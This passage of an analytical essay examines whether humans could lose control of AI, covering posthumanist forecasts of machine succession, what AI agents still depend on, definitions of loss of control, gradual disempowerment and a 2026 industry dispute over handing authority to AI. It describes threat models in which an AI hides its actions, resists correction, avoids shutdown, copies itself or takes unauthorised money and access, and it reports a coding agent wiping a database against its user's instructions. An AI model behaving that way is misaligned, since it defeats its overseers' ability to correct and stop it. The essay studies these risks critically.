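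These cases contradict Ellul's strong conclusion. People's decisions have changed which technologies a society uses and whom they benefit, and some of those decisions have lasted for decades. The cases don't refute the premises about dependence, speed, unforeseen effects and competition, because none of those premises requires technology to have a will or to follow a fixed path. Together, the premises support the more limited claim that societies lose control of a technology unless somebody has the authority and the motive to intervene.

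Intervention was also easier in the ozone case than it would be for AI. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, they could develop substitutes, and scientists could measure the damage. AI agents have many more uses and makers, and a company that restricts its own agents may lose customers long before anyone can show that the restriction prevented harm.

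## Why do posthumanists expect machines to become independent of people?

Samuel Butler thought machines would go on needing people for some time, but some later writers expect that need to end. Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Richard Sutton predict that intelligent machines, or people who have merged with them, will succeed humanity. These writers are often called posthumanists, but the name also covers two groups with very different views, neither of which makes a forecast. The philosopher David Roden asks what it would mean for something to become posthuman, without claiming that anything will. Critical posthumanists, among them Donna Haraway, Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti, don't expect machines to become independent of people, because they deny that people were ever separate from their technology.

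### From faster computers to independent machines

In a 1998 article, the roboticist Moravec estimated how fast a computer would need to be to match the human brain by comparing the retina of the eye with robot vision programs. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which suggests that matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

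The estimate is crude, but the argument can hold even if it is far off. Kurzweil, an inventor, used a figure 100 times higher in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, a hundredfold underestimate delays the predicted date by less than seven years.

Moravec was roughly right about the hardware. A graphics card that went on sale for $1,999 in 2025 does about 100 trillion simple calculations a second. But robots have not kept up, as Figure's trials in rented homes showed. Moravec himself wrote in 1988 that it was easier for computers to match adults at board games than to match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving.

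In 1993 Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, added the idea of self-improvement. He argued that if people could build something more intelligent than themselves, it could build something more intelligent still, and so on. He said he would be surprised if this began before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) explains that the argument needs an "extendible" technology, one that produces greater intelligence when it is improved. Having children doesn't qualify because, as the philosopher David Chalmers noted, getting better at conceiving them wouldn't make them more intelligent. It is still uncertain whether AI qualifies. AI agents have improved their own code, but in Epoch AI's test they could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

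Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn from reward, relies less on hardware. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he argues that no government or other body can decide for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. He adds that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time, and concludes from these four premises that succession by AI, or by people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He had earlier put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

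Sutton's last step is the weakest. Intelligence helps explain why humans dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest people seldom govern countries. A machine that could outthink everyone would still stop when its owner cut the power, unless it had persuaded somebody to keep it running, earned enough to pay for electricity, or built robots that could run a power station. Moravec deals with this dependence better, because he expects robots to take over industry before they maintain and reproduce themselves without help. Kurzweil largely avoids the problem by predicting that people will merge with their machines, which would leave no separate machines to become independent.

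### Would succession be good?

In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) describes AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and concludes that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This doesn't follow, because ageing is inevitable too and people still have good reasons to slow it down. Even if machines were certain to succeed humanity, people might be able to affect when that happened and what the machines were like. Vinge made much the same forecast as Sutton and thought human extinction was one possible result.

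The inference also fails in reverse, because someone could believe that a civilisation of happy, intelligent machines would be better than ours and still think that nobody will ever manage to build one.

The moral claim therefore needs its own support. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and thought people should help them and eventually step aside. Sutton similarly suggests that people can choose to see them as offspring. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. The comparison with children is partly apt, since most parents accept that their children will outlive them and live by different values. But parents don't usually accept that their children may take their home while they are still living in it. The comparison also assumes that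 the machines would have lives that could go well, but a machine could lack such a life however intelligent it was.

### Roden's "wide human"

Roden makes a more modest claim, which he calls speculative posthumanism, that technical change could cause descendants of present-day humans to stop being human. Transhumanism, by contrast, is the view that people should use technology to extend their abilities. The transhumanist Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. Roden prefers the word "alteration" because a change could bring losses as well as gains. In *Star Trek*, for example, the Borg are a powerful collective whose members can no longer reflect or act for themselves.

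Roden begins with the network of people and the things that depend on them, which he calls the "wide human", rather than defining humans by an essence, such as reason, that posthumans would lack. Something belongs to the wide human if it cannot keep functioning without the network and contributes to it in some way. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and domestic animals all belong. So do biological humans, whom Roden calls "narrow" humans to distinguish the species from the network.

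People depend on the network about as much as it depends on them. Roden points out that nobody can do arithmetic with very large numbers by instinct. We rely on written numerals and learned methods such as long division. Technology has also changed human bodies. Dairy farming, for instance, favoured people whose genes let them digest milk as adults.

Descent is "wide" as well. A wide descendant is anything that results from a technical process that began in some part of the network, or in another wide descendant. A child with edited genes would qualify, and so would an AI program with no biological ancestors. According to Roden's "disconnection thesis", a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

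1. Technical alteration has made it stop belonging to the wide human.
2. It is a wide descendant of something that meets the first condition.

To leave the network, something must be able to function and replicate outside it. A solar-powered probe that ran for centuries without human help would not have left if it couldn't make another probe. A pig that escapes and breeds in the forest does both, but it isn't posthuman because no technical change made this possible. An odd consequence of this definition is that a machine built by posthuman machines would be posthuman even if it later came to depend on people.

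### Functional autonomy

Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, applies the thesis only to agents, because an abandoned ship might otherwise seem to meet the conditions for leaving the network once nobody had a use for it. He uses a minimal idea of agency, which he calls functional autonomy, to avoid assuming that every agent must think like a person.

In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden calls a self-maintaining system functionally autonomous if it can use other things for its own functioning or become useful to something larger. Functional autonomy comes in degrees. Arthritis reduces it by limiting what a person can do, and learning a skill increases it. A delivery robot that began to collect scrap metal and patch its own casing would gain some functional autonomy, because the metal would now serve a purpose that the robot's owner had not set.

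Functional autonomy is much less demanding than Kant's idea of self-government. A system can have it without reasoning about its principles or even using language. Roden's examples include a solitary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. Disconnection does not require superhuman intelligence, although Roden thinks beings less capable than humans are unlikely to manage it.

### Why Roden thinks nobody can judge posthumans in advance

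People should consider the consequences of what they create, but posthumans might be so different that human standards would not apply to them. Vinge speculated that closely connected minds might have no lasting sense of self, and it is hard to say what would make life go well for such a being. Roden (2010) argued in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* that this is a problem for transhumanists, because they cannot evaluate radically nonhuman beings by standards such as personal autonomy, yet cannot responsibly ignore them.

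The disconnection thesis does not help predict what posthumans would be like, because it specifies only that they are independent. They might come from AI, synthetic biology or some technology that nobody has thought of. Roden argues that only a working prototype can prove for certain that a technology is feasible. He also expects disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could work out the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Observers of a first disconnection might be able to predict later ones of the same kind. As a comparison, he cites the nineteenth-century logic of George Boole and Gottlob Frege. It became part of the basis for programming languages, but nobody at the time could have predicted its effects on industry.

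In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2011) concludes that if we want to evaluate posthumans, we have an interest in making or becoming them. Roden calls this an "affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration".

Roden answers the obvious objection that people should not create something that might be terrible just to find out what it is like. He argues that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving up a technology. A more reasonable rule would require some evidence of danger before banning a technology, but he thinks that evidence won't exist until a disconnection is close.

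That answer defeats only the strictest kind of caution. People have to weigh their interest in knowing what posthumans are like against other interests, including staying alive, and they might be unable to reverse the experiment. They also don't need to understand a posthuman's experience to foresee some dangers. Any machines that copied themselves would need energy and materials, which people need too. Roden's conditions also suggest warning signs, such as machines starting to run their own power supply and replace their own parts. Observers could notice these signs before the machines became fully independent, and could slow the process down.

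### Objections to disconnection

Roden set out the full theory in *Posthuman Life* (2014). Rick Searle's review, *The King of Weird Futures* (Utopia or Dystopia, 2015), questions why breaking away should matter so much. He argues that humans have always changed along with their tools, so whatever comes next might be one more stage of the same history. Isolation made animals on the Galápagos Islands diverge from their relatives, but technology now develops quickly and everywhere at once. Searle therefore expects the strangest changes to come from inside the wide human, which has far more resources than anything that splits off. Roden replied in the comments that he had some sympathy with this criticism, and he called the point about the source of the strangeness "extremely well made".

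Roden could have replied that his thesis defines what it is to be posthuman and doesn't predict where the largest changes will occur, but Searle's objection still shows that independence is a poor measure of importance. A machine that managed a country's food supply could transform human life while still relying on people for repairs, and a colony of self-copying robots on the sea floor might affect hardly anyone despite being completely independent.

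Searle also thinks people should draw on the lessons of history when deciding which posthumans to allow. He wants posthumans to suffer less than we do, and worries about any that emerge from military or corporate competition. Kasper Raus, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that a posthuman could be an agent without being a moral agent, since morality also involves motivation and emotion. In later work, Roden accepts that agents need not be persons or answer to shared norms. This makes his view more consistent, but also makes creating such agents riskier.

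In later work, Roden imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which could change any detail of its own structure without losing the power to do so again. If nobody can infer beliefs and desires from a physical description, the agent could not predict what it would believe or want after changing itself. The concepts of belief and desire would then be useless to the agent, and to people trying to understand it. Roden admits that such an agent may be impossible in our world. But if such agents are possible, people might not recognise them as agents, and he accepts that his thesis then gives no way to tell when a disconnection has happened. The 2013 version is more useful because people can check whether a machine still depends on them.

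### Decisions shared between people and devices

Like Roden, critical posthumanists start from the mutual dependence of people and technology, but they draw a different conclusion from it. Braidotti (2016) traces the movement to criticism of "Man" as the model for all humans and criticism of ranking humans above other species. In *Critical Posthumanism Ten Years On*, Herbrechter (2024) accepts that people and technology evolve together but argues against the idea that technology develops by itself.

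Hayles criticises the forecasters in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), which opens with Moravec's suggestion that a robot surgeon could copy a mind from a brain into a computer. According to Electronic Book Review, she thinks that treating information as if it had no body revives Descartes's division between mind and matter.

*Unthought* (2017) describes "cognitive assemblages", arrangements of people and devices that interpret information and make decisions together. One example is the traffic control system in Los Angeles. Sensors in the roads register passing cars, software adjusts the traffic lights, and staff in a control centre watch for unusual patterns and can step in. Drivers respond to the lights and to each other, which changes what the sensors register next.

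Suppose a traffic light stays green for an extra ten seconds. The software extended it because of sensor readings, a rule an engineer wrote and an operator's decision not to override it. Nobody commands the whole system, so asking which change would affect the outcome most is more useful than asking who is in command. Some people have far more influence than others. An operator can override one junction, while an engineer who gives buses priority over cars can affect the whole city.

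This fits well with the tracking condition for meaningful human control, which isn't limited to operators' reasons. The tracing condition is harder to meet, because everyone involved can plausibly say that someone else is responsible. A city that shares decisions among people and devices still needs someone who understands the whole arrangement and will take responsibility for it.

In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Wolfendale (2018) objects that critical posthumanists tend to ally themselves with theories that all matter has agency. He would rather explain how language and technology made reasoning possible in one animal species, and how reason might eventually separate from that species. His objection applies less to Hayles, who distinguishes things that interpret information from those that do not, such as rocks.

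Hayles's account of how people and machines work together now is convincing, but it doesn't show that they must always do so. Roden accepts that they are thoroughly entangled but still thinks part of the system could become independent. Whether any part is close to doing so depends on what machines still need from people.

### What an AI agent and a data centre still need

In 2013 Roden wrote that AI failed his test because it depended on people to build and maintain it, and on other human artefacts to power it. An AI agent and the data centre it runs in both still fail the test.

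| Need | AI agent | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Runs on processors that somebody else owns | Has to replace its processors as they fail or become outdated |
| Power | Depends on the data centre's supply | Depends on a grid, or on fuel and crews for its own generators |
| Repair | Can fix software but not hardware | Depends on technicians to replace broken parts |
| Money | Spends from an account that a person or company provides | Depends on customers and investors |
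| Legal standing | Cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name | Belongs to a company that can |

The best evidence that machines are becoming less dependent on people comes from routine operation. In 2018 Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres, which cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average. Operators could take over at any time. In 2024 Meta described 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times, about once every three hours, but software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual intervention.

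Software can route work around a broken chip, but a person still has to replace it. If 1% of a data centre's chips failed for good each month and nobody replaced them, about 70% would still work after three years. Computing capacity would therefore decline slowly, unless a failed pump or transformer stopped everything at once. Machines may next become less dependent on people for repairs, because companies can design data centres around robots, as they do with warehouses. Repairs there would be much easier for a robot than tidying an unfamiliar home.

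Agents have also become somewhat less dependent on people for money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. An anonymous fan then created a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts, and Truth Terminal's holdings rose above $1 million. But the money came from people who found the chatbot entertaining, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the skills an agent would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. The best models could rent computers online but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Newer models are much more capable, so those results probably understate what agents can do now.

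AI has taken over parts of chip design, but not manufacture. In 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified a circuit for one of the company's future AI chips. The most advanced chips still require lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells commercially, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers. Similarly, a program can save electricity or schedule its use, but people still build the power stations and repair the lines.

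Machines' legal dependence on people has hardly weakened. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be the inventor on a patent, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might already allow software to run a company with no human members, though a person would still have to set the company up. But an AI agent operating illegally might not need legal standing if it could pay people to act for it.

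These needs also depend on one another. A robot that replaces chips needs a factory to make them, and the factory needs power, chemicals and spare parts. Any group of machines that could survive without people would probably need to include mines, factories, power stations and transport. Moravec's sequence, in which robots first take over industry, is therefore more plausible than a sudden escape by one very intelligent program.

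Until then, people could in principle stop the machines by withholding what they need. In practice, a technician who refused to replace a data centre's chips would probably lose the job to someone willing to do it, because the employer and its customers want the machines to keep running.

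## When has control over machines been lost?

Someone who could switch off a machine, but would lose a business or a job by doing so, still has some control over it, though perhaps not much. Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how much control must be lost.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over a hundred experts wrote for governments, counts control as lost only when AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes cases in which people passively give it up. The code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

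Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, compare such definitions using a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. A literal reading of the EU code would count this as loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but a definition that requires regaining control to be very difficult would not. A reasonable middle position is that control is lost when no person or institution can reliably direct, correct or stop a machine or system of machines. This excludes the database case, because the company could still stop the agent, but it doesn't require the loss to be permanent.

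These definitions concern whether anybody has control, not who has it. A dictator with an obedient army of machines would not have lost control of them, although everyone else in the country would have no say in what the machines did.

### Grades of loss

Stix and colleagues grade events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop.

| Grade | Harm | Stopping it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
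| Deviation | Limited | Easy | An agent buys an item when its user only asked it to find the cheapest |
| Bounded loss of control | Severe | Difficult and costly, but possible | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal | Impossible | Human extinction |

They set the boundary between the lowest two grades at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a threshold the US government once used for national-level cyberattacks. They found 40 scenarios of lost control in 130 works, but only 12 were specific enough for their cost to be estimated. Of those 12, eight were bounded and four were strict.

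Stix and colleagues used the same cost figure for harm and for persistence because they could not estimate separately how hard each event would be to stop. Their graph therefore cannot show a change that does little visible damage but that nobody can undo, which is a serious gap in the scheme. They also exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, although they call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it happened.

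The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a similar gap. It proposes warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any sign of trouble, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. The signs are behaviours of AI systems, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. A country could therefore hand every important decision to software that showed none of these behaviours and still be at level 0.

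### Autonomy without loss of control

When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, the descent took about seven minutes and radio signals took about eleven to reach Earth, so nobody could have intervened. The spacecraft chose its own landing spot within limits engineers had set beforehand, and they could command the rover again once it was down. They had accepted a short period without control in a place where a mistake could destroy only the rover.

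People can also have weak control over machines with little autonomy. A bank may depend on decades-old software that makes no choices but that no current employee understands well enough to change safely.

The Safety Report says an AI system could escape control by its own actions only if it had sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. High autonomy helps provide the opportunity, but not the capabilities or the tendency.

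### A system that acts against its overseers

To undermine control, a system would have to hide what it was doing, carry out long plans despite obstacles, and defeat people's attempts to stop it. It might also have to copy itself to other computers. It would still depend on people for chips, power and repairs.

A system could try to escape control because somebody instructed it to. More researchers worry about misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. This can happen when training rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, or when a model learns the wrong general lesson from its examples. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, since correction would prevent it from achieving that goal.

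A system's opportunity to escape control depends on how critical its surroundings are, what it can access and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has far less opportunity than an agent that can rent computers and move money.

AI models have shown simple versions of some of these behaviours in tests. Experts disagree widely about the risk: some doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction plausible. Doubts about ability have become harder to defend. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that agents could not yet work alone for long enough, but the tasks they can complete have become much longer since then. However, finishing a long software task is still much easier for an agent than evading people who are trying to stop it.

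All three conditions have to hold, so removing any one of them reduces the risk. Permissions are the easiest to change, because a company can withdraw an agent's access to money without solving any scientific problem. This protection weakens as systems become more capable, because a capable enough system might obtain access that nobody gave it.

### Ordering, then pricing, then hiring

People can also lose control to machines that always follow instructions. Suppose a chain of hardware shops with annual sales of £100 million and a profit of £3 million first lets an AI agent order its stock. If the agent has done badly after three months, the managers can switch it off and have the buyers phone suppliers again. Switching back costs the chain some overtime pay and leaves it with some unsold paint.

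Next, the chain lets an agent set prices and change them every day in response to competitors. The ordering agent now bases its forecasts on those prices. If the managers went back to weekly price lists, they would react too slowly to rivals. Suppose this cost the chain one percentage point of margin, or £1 million a year. The chain could still afford it, but would lose a third of its profit.

Finally, an agent takes over hiring. It shortlists three candidates for each job and a manager picks one. After five years, the staff are people who work well with the software, and the last buyer who ordered stock by hand has retired. To reverse all three steps, the chain would need perhaps 20 new specialists at £60,000 each. Their £1.2 million cost, on top of the £1 million in lost margin, would leave £0.8 million of profit. Mistakes by a team that has never done the work would reduce that further.

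The managers can still legally switch off any of the agents. But taking back just the ordering has become much more expensive because the company has changed around the ordering agent, which is the same as before. Reviewing only the newest agent at each step would miss this.

Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives three reasons why a handover could become irreversible. AI systems in charge might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems might be too costly and complex. The last two already apply to the hardware chain. It could get out of this position by hiring buyers from a competitor that still trains them, but if a whole economy had automated the work, there would be no such competitor.

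### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend this reasoning to whole societies and call the result gradual disempowerment. They begin by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but also because these institutions need human labour and cooperation. Mumford made this point about authoritarian rulers, and it also applies to companies, which have to pay the skilled staff they need.

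If AI replaces that labour, institutions have less reason to look after people. A state funded by taxes from AI companies could neglect its citizens' education without losing revenue. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of their profits influencing politicians and public opinion. The resulting policies would increase those profits, giving the companies more influence. Losing influence in one area would therefore make it harder to regain it through another. Like Winner's technological drift and Hendrycks's selection argument, this process doesn't require a machine that wants power.

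States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent for disempowerment, since many of them give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that disempowerment is avoidable and depends on how strong a country's institutions are before the revenue arrives.

People could also keep an income by owning shares in AI companies or by taxing them. That would solve much of the poverty problem, but an income that depends on a government's goodwill is less secure than one the government itself depends on. Shareholders would be more secure only if courts kept enforcing their rights.

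*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the more basic objection that handing decisions to AI that shares human values could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Such AI might even increase people's effective control over what happens. The essay also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and rates these scenarios as about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

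The point about effective control holds when people can take the decision back. A patient who lets a better surgeon operate gets more of what they want, and can choose another surgeon next time. Control would not be lost if AI systems returned a decision whenever people asked and people were still able to make it. The suggestion about dealing with problems as they emerge is weaker, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the ability to respond to decline.

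In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the paper's authors argued that loyal AI might not be enough even if everybody had it. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might compete to make threats they could not take back. The author was unsure which would happen, and thought the main uncertainty was whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Nobody has good evidence on this yet. Human history doesn't settle it, because better-educated countries have both signed arms treaties and built larger arsenals.

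### Can institutions keep control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations and laws have to change before a new technology has its full effect. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They also describe ways to control a machine that fall between approving its every action and trusting it completely, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and restricted permissions. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, partly because badly controlled systems would make too many costly mistakes to make business sense.

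Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). They pointed out that people had taken up chatbots very quickly, including for professional work, without waiting for their institutions to adapt. They also saw no reason for progress to stop near the human level, and thought the usual checks might fail beyond it.

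In a joint essay in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the forecasters agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They also agreed that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. Much of the remaining dispute between the two sides was therefore about timing.

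Events since then have supported the forecasters' view on speed, at least in programming. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of controls is still useful, and driverless taxis show that regulators and customers can punish a careless company. But people may do badly at jobs that consist of controlling AI, because they are poor at noticing rare faults. Institutions will need to create such jobs and test whether they work.

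### Should anyone build fully autonomous AI?

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025) that the risk to people rises as they give up more control. By "fully autonomous" they mean agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a huge Soviet missile attack and staff found the error by checking other systems.

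Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a narrower definition in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025). They define a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They worry most that such a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. They reject a time limit on the ban because some of their arguments would apply however good the technology became.

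A coding agent with every permission check switched off comes close to meeting Mitchell and colleagues' definition, because it can write and run almost anything. It is far from meeting Adewumi and colleagues' narrower definition, because its user sets the goal. A legal ban based on the broader definition would affect a lot of ordinary programming, while one based on the narrower definition would affect hardly any current product.

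Opponents of a limit can point to tasks in which human involvement makes the result worse. An airbag that waited for approval would be useless, and if a driverless car crashes less often than people do, requiring a driver leads to more deaths. Adewumi and colleagues cite Riesen's similar moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably follow the laws of war, but object that it doesn't explain whose laws would apply or how anyone would verify the weapons' reliability. A limit could also fail if some countries ignored it, or do little good if companies satisfied it with a supervisor who approves everything.

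These are good objections to requiring a person at every step. They are much weaker against a ban on systems that choose their own ultimate goals and that nobody can stop, since neither airbags nor taxis need those features. Such a ban would give up few benefits that anyone can now identify. But it would be difficult to enforce, because a system can gradually become hard to stop without its developer intending it.

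### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, handing over decisions to AI became a matter of public argument among AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

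Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software from start to finish. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if giving up self-determination would bring efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports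 that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction is useful for a single decision. A good safety record is a reason to let a machine drive, but not to let it decide where roads go or who pays for them. The distinction is harder to apply when one machine takes on many tasks. Ordering, pricing and hiring are all tasks, but software that does all three largely runs the company. Distributing an economy's resources, as in Amodei's 2024 example, is close to governing even if people supply the values.

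Amodei makes an exception for AI that builds the next generation of AI. He wants humans to supervise it, because capabilities might otherwise advance faster than people can control. Altman has also called for caution about this, so the companies' leaders disagree less about where the danger lies than their public argument suggests. Their companies all sell products that take over more work, and none of the leaders has proposed a precise point at which performing a collection of tasks becomes governing.

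### Signs that control is weakening

RAND suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. Overrides may fall because the system is making fewer mistakes or because people are checking less carefully. Suppose a company's AI agent makes 1,000 decisions a month, of which 50 are wrong, and staff catch 40. A year later only 20 are wrong, but staff catch 4. The number of mistakes that get through has risen from 10 to 16, even though the agent has improved. To notice this, the company has to check a sample of decisions afterwards or plant mistakes for staff to find.

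Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. For companies that use AI to develop AI, they propose tracking the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what each system has permission to do. They would be especially concerned if high-stakes use and the number of defects rose together.

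*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) instead measures which groups can settle a decision. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are enough. If all five members are human, so are all ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one all-human group is left. If they take a third seat, people lose the power to decide by themselves, although two are still on the committee, and the three AI systems can outvote them.

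Counting votes would miss what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, in which AI determines the options people see. All five members could be human and still choose only from a list that software had drawn up, like the hardware chain's managers with their three candidates. An organisation could detect this by having people draw up some lists independently and checking which options the software had left out.

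Signs of a system working against its overseers would include concealed errors, attempts to avoid shutdown, and access or money that nobody authorised. Even one confirmed case deserves investigation, because a system that hides its actions makes every other measure less reliable.

The most direct test for a gradual handover is to try taking a decision back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. The hardware chain could switch off its ordering agent for a week each year and have staff order the stock. If staff need two days to get the shelves back to normal in the first year and three weeks in the second, the chain is losing control of its ordering, even if the agent has never placed a bad order.
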